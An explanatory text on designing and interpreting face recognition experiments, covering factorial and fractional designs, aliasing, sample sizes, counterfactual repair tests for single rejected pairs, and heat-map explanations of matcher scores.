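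Researchers sometimes confuse confounding, a property of the data, with interaction, a property of how the matcher responds. Lee and colleagues, studying the Point and Shoot videos, expected the tripod camera to do best, but one algorithm verified 48% of the tripod's genuine pairs at an FMR of 1%, compared with 69% for two of the handheld cameras. They concluded that camera and environment interacted because the two were confounded. A simpler explanation is that the tripod camera filmed all six scenes, including the hardest outdoor ones, while those two handheld cameras filmed only three. The algorithm verified 93% of the tripod pairs in which people picked up a phone in one video and read a paper in the other.

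### Designs for more than two factors

Testing every combination of five two-level factors takes 32 tests. *Sensitivity Analysis for Biometric Systems* (Lee, Filliben and colleagues, 2012) compares this full design with designs that need fewer tests, using a simulated chemical process whose true effects were known. The catalyst had the largest effect, changing the output by 19.5 percentage points on average.

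| Design | Tests | Estimated effect of the catalyst |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 32 | 19.5 |
| Half of the combinations | 16 | 20.5 |
| A quarter of the combinations | 8 | 20.25 |
| One factor at a time | 6 | 2.0 |

The one-factor design ranked the catalyst last of the five factors because it tested the catalyst at only one temperature, where it had little effect. The catalyst interacted strongly with temperature. The team then used a fractional design with eight factors on a NIST iris recognition system. Six of the factors and four of the 28 possible two-way interactions accounted for most of the differences in performance.

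A *fractional factorial* design runs a balanced selection of the combinations, and the saving has a price. Suppose an analyst wants to add dim light to blur and pose, but can afford only four of the eight combinations:

| Blur | Pose | Light | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Frontal | Dim | 2% |
| Blurred | Frontal | Bright | 5% |
| Sharp | Profile | Bright | 8% |
| Blurred | Profile | Dim | 30% |

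Each pair of factors is balanced because all four combinations of their levels occur once. Suppose dim light has no effect, so the error rates are the same as in the original example. The average FNMR is 16% in dim light and 6.5% in bright light, and the analyst would conclude that dim light adds 9.5 points. That difference is half the interaction between blur and pose. The analyst cannot separate the effect of light from this interaction because the light is dim exactly when blur and pose are both absent or both present. Statisticians call the two effects *aliased*.

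Running more tests allows a safer choice of combinations. *Fractional factorial designs*, a statistics textbook chapter, gives an example with five factors, A to E, and tests of 16 of the 32 possible combinations. The effect of B is aliased with the three-way interaction of C, D and E, which is often small enough to ignore. But the interaction between B and C is aliased with the one between D and E. A different choice of 16 combinations, based on all five factors, would alias each two-way interaction with a three-way one instead.

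Head angle needs more than two levels, because Lu and colleagues found that accuracy changed little up to 30 degrees and then dropped. Connor and Young (1961), in *Fractional Factorial Designs for Experiments With Factors at Two and Three Levels*, published ready-made plans for experiments that combine two-level and three-level factors. With these plans, researchers can estimate individual effects and two-way interactions separately, provided that higher-order interactions are negligible.

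For face recognition, the right design depends on how the images are made. Applying all 32 combinations of five digital changes to 10,000 pairs by computer requires only 320,000 comparisons, so there is little reason to test only a fraction of the combinations. Photographing every person under 32 conditions is much harder. A sensible compromise is to photograph a few poses and lighting conditions, then add every combination of blur and compression by computer.

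Each cell also needs enough pairs. With 1,000 independent pairs in each of the four cells of the original example, the 19-point interaction has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. With 100 pairs per cell, the margin is about 12 points.

Leaving out one combination of conditions can make it impossible to estimate how the conditions interact. XAIface's *Progress report on influencing factors and models (v2)*, from a European project on explaining face recognition, describes a 2020 study of face masks by Damer and colleagues. They took the new pictures without a mask in daylight, with a mask in daylight, and with a mask under artificial light. Accuracy was worst with a mask under artificial light. Without pictures of unmasked faces under artificial light, nobody can tell whether that light harms recognition generally or mainly when people wear masks.

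### One rejected pair

Error rates describe groups of pairs, but an investigator may need to explain one rejection. Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and a genuine pair in which one image is blurred and turned scores 0.22. The investigator repairs one condition at a time and scores the pair again:

| Version of the image | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred and turned | 0.22 | Rejected |
| Sharp and turned | 0.33 | Accepted |
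| Blurred and frontal | 0.35 | Accepted |
| Sharp and frontal | 0.45 | Accepted |

Repairing either blur or pose would have prevented the error, so in this sense both caused the matcher to reject the pair. Repairing pose raises the score slightly more, but that doesn't make pose responsible for more of the error, because a rejection is all or nothing. The Shapley rule, if applied to the decision, would assign half the error to each condition, as it would for any scores that led to the same four decisions.

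The answer also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.34, repairing only the blur would no longer be enough, but repairing only the pose still would. In a worse pair, neither repair might be enough on its own. For example, if the score were 0.12 and rose to 0.23 after repairing the blur, 0.25 after repairing the pose and 0.36 after repairing both, either condition alone would be enough to cause a rejection. Repairing just one would therefore not remove the error, although the two together explain it.

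The repairs are difficult outside the laboratory. If a computer added the blur, the investigator still has the sharp original, but for a real failure, software can only estimate the missing detail. *von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model-based Deep learning* (2017) lists high pose and poor resolution as the main features of its errors on IJB-A, and proposes enlarging low-resolution images with super-resolution software. A higher score afterward could come from false detail the software added. A new photograph is more reliable, but its lighting and expression may differ too. The investigator can also add similar blur to a good picture of the same person and check whether the matcher then rejects it.

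When a repair raises the score only slightly, an investigator should also test how much the score changes with small shifts in the eye landmarks. In *Predicting Performance of a Face Recognition System Based on Image Quality*, two groups of people who marked the same eyes differed by up to four pixels, with the eyes about 70 pixels apart. The investigator should shift the landmarks by similar amounts and score each version again. If those shifts move the score by 0.05, a repaired score of 0.33 is too close to the threshold to show that blur was decisive.

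### What heat maps add

Heat maps offer another kind of explanation for a single comparison, by colouring the parts of a face that influenced the score. Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi (2025), in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, developed a method for networks that produce embeddings:

1. Put two photographs of one person through the network and calculate their cosine similarity.
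2. Work backwards through the network to find how a small change at each position in a chosen layer would affect that similarity.
3. Multiply this by how strongly the layer responded at that position, and keep only the positive contributions.

They applied it to 1,000 celebrities and nine networks. The nose contained 19% to 30% of the most influential 1% of pixels, depending on the network. To check the maps, they blacked out those pixels, and similarity fell by 0.115 on average, compared with 0.029 for the same number of randomly chosen pixels. The positions came from one network's maps, but blacking them out also lowered similarity for the other eight, which is good evidence that the maps find pixels that matter.

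The evidence for patterns specific to each person is more mixed. Maps of the same person overlapped by 0.20 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the network and layer, while maps of different people overlapped by 0.04 to 0.13. But for one person, the nose's share of the most influential pixels ranged from 4% to 44% between photographs. For another, glasses made up 15% of these pixels, so part of an apparently personal pattern may come from what the person wears.

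A heat map does not show why a genuine pair failed. Blur affects the whole face and a turned head moves every feature, so neither corresponds to a coloured region. This method also keeps only positive contributions, so the map shows what supported the match, not what lowered the score. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that black pixels may disturb lighter faces more, so the drop in similarity in the blackout check partly depends on the colour of the mask.

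A repair test can show that the matcher would have accepted the pair if one condition had been different, but it doesn't show which part of the face made the difference. The two methods can be combined. If a map highlights a pair of glasses, the investigator can photograph the person again without them, under conditions that are otherwise as similar as possible, and see whether the score rises above the threshold.
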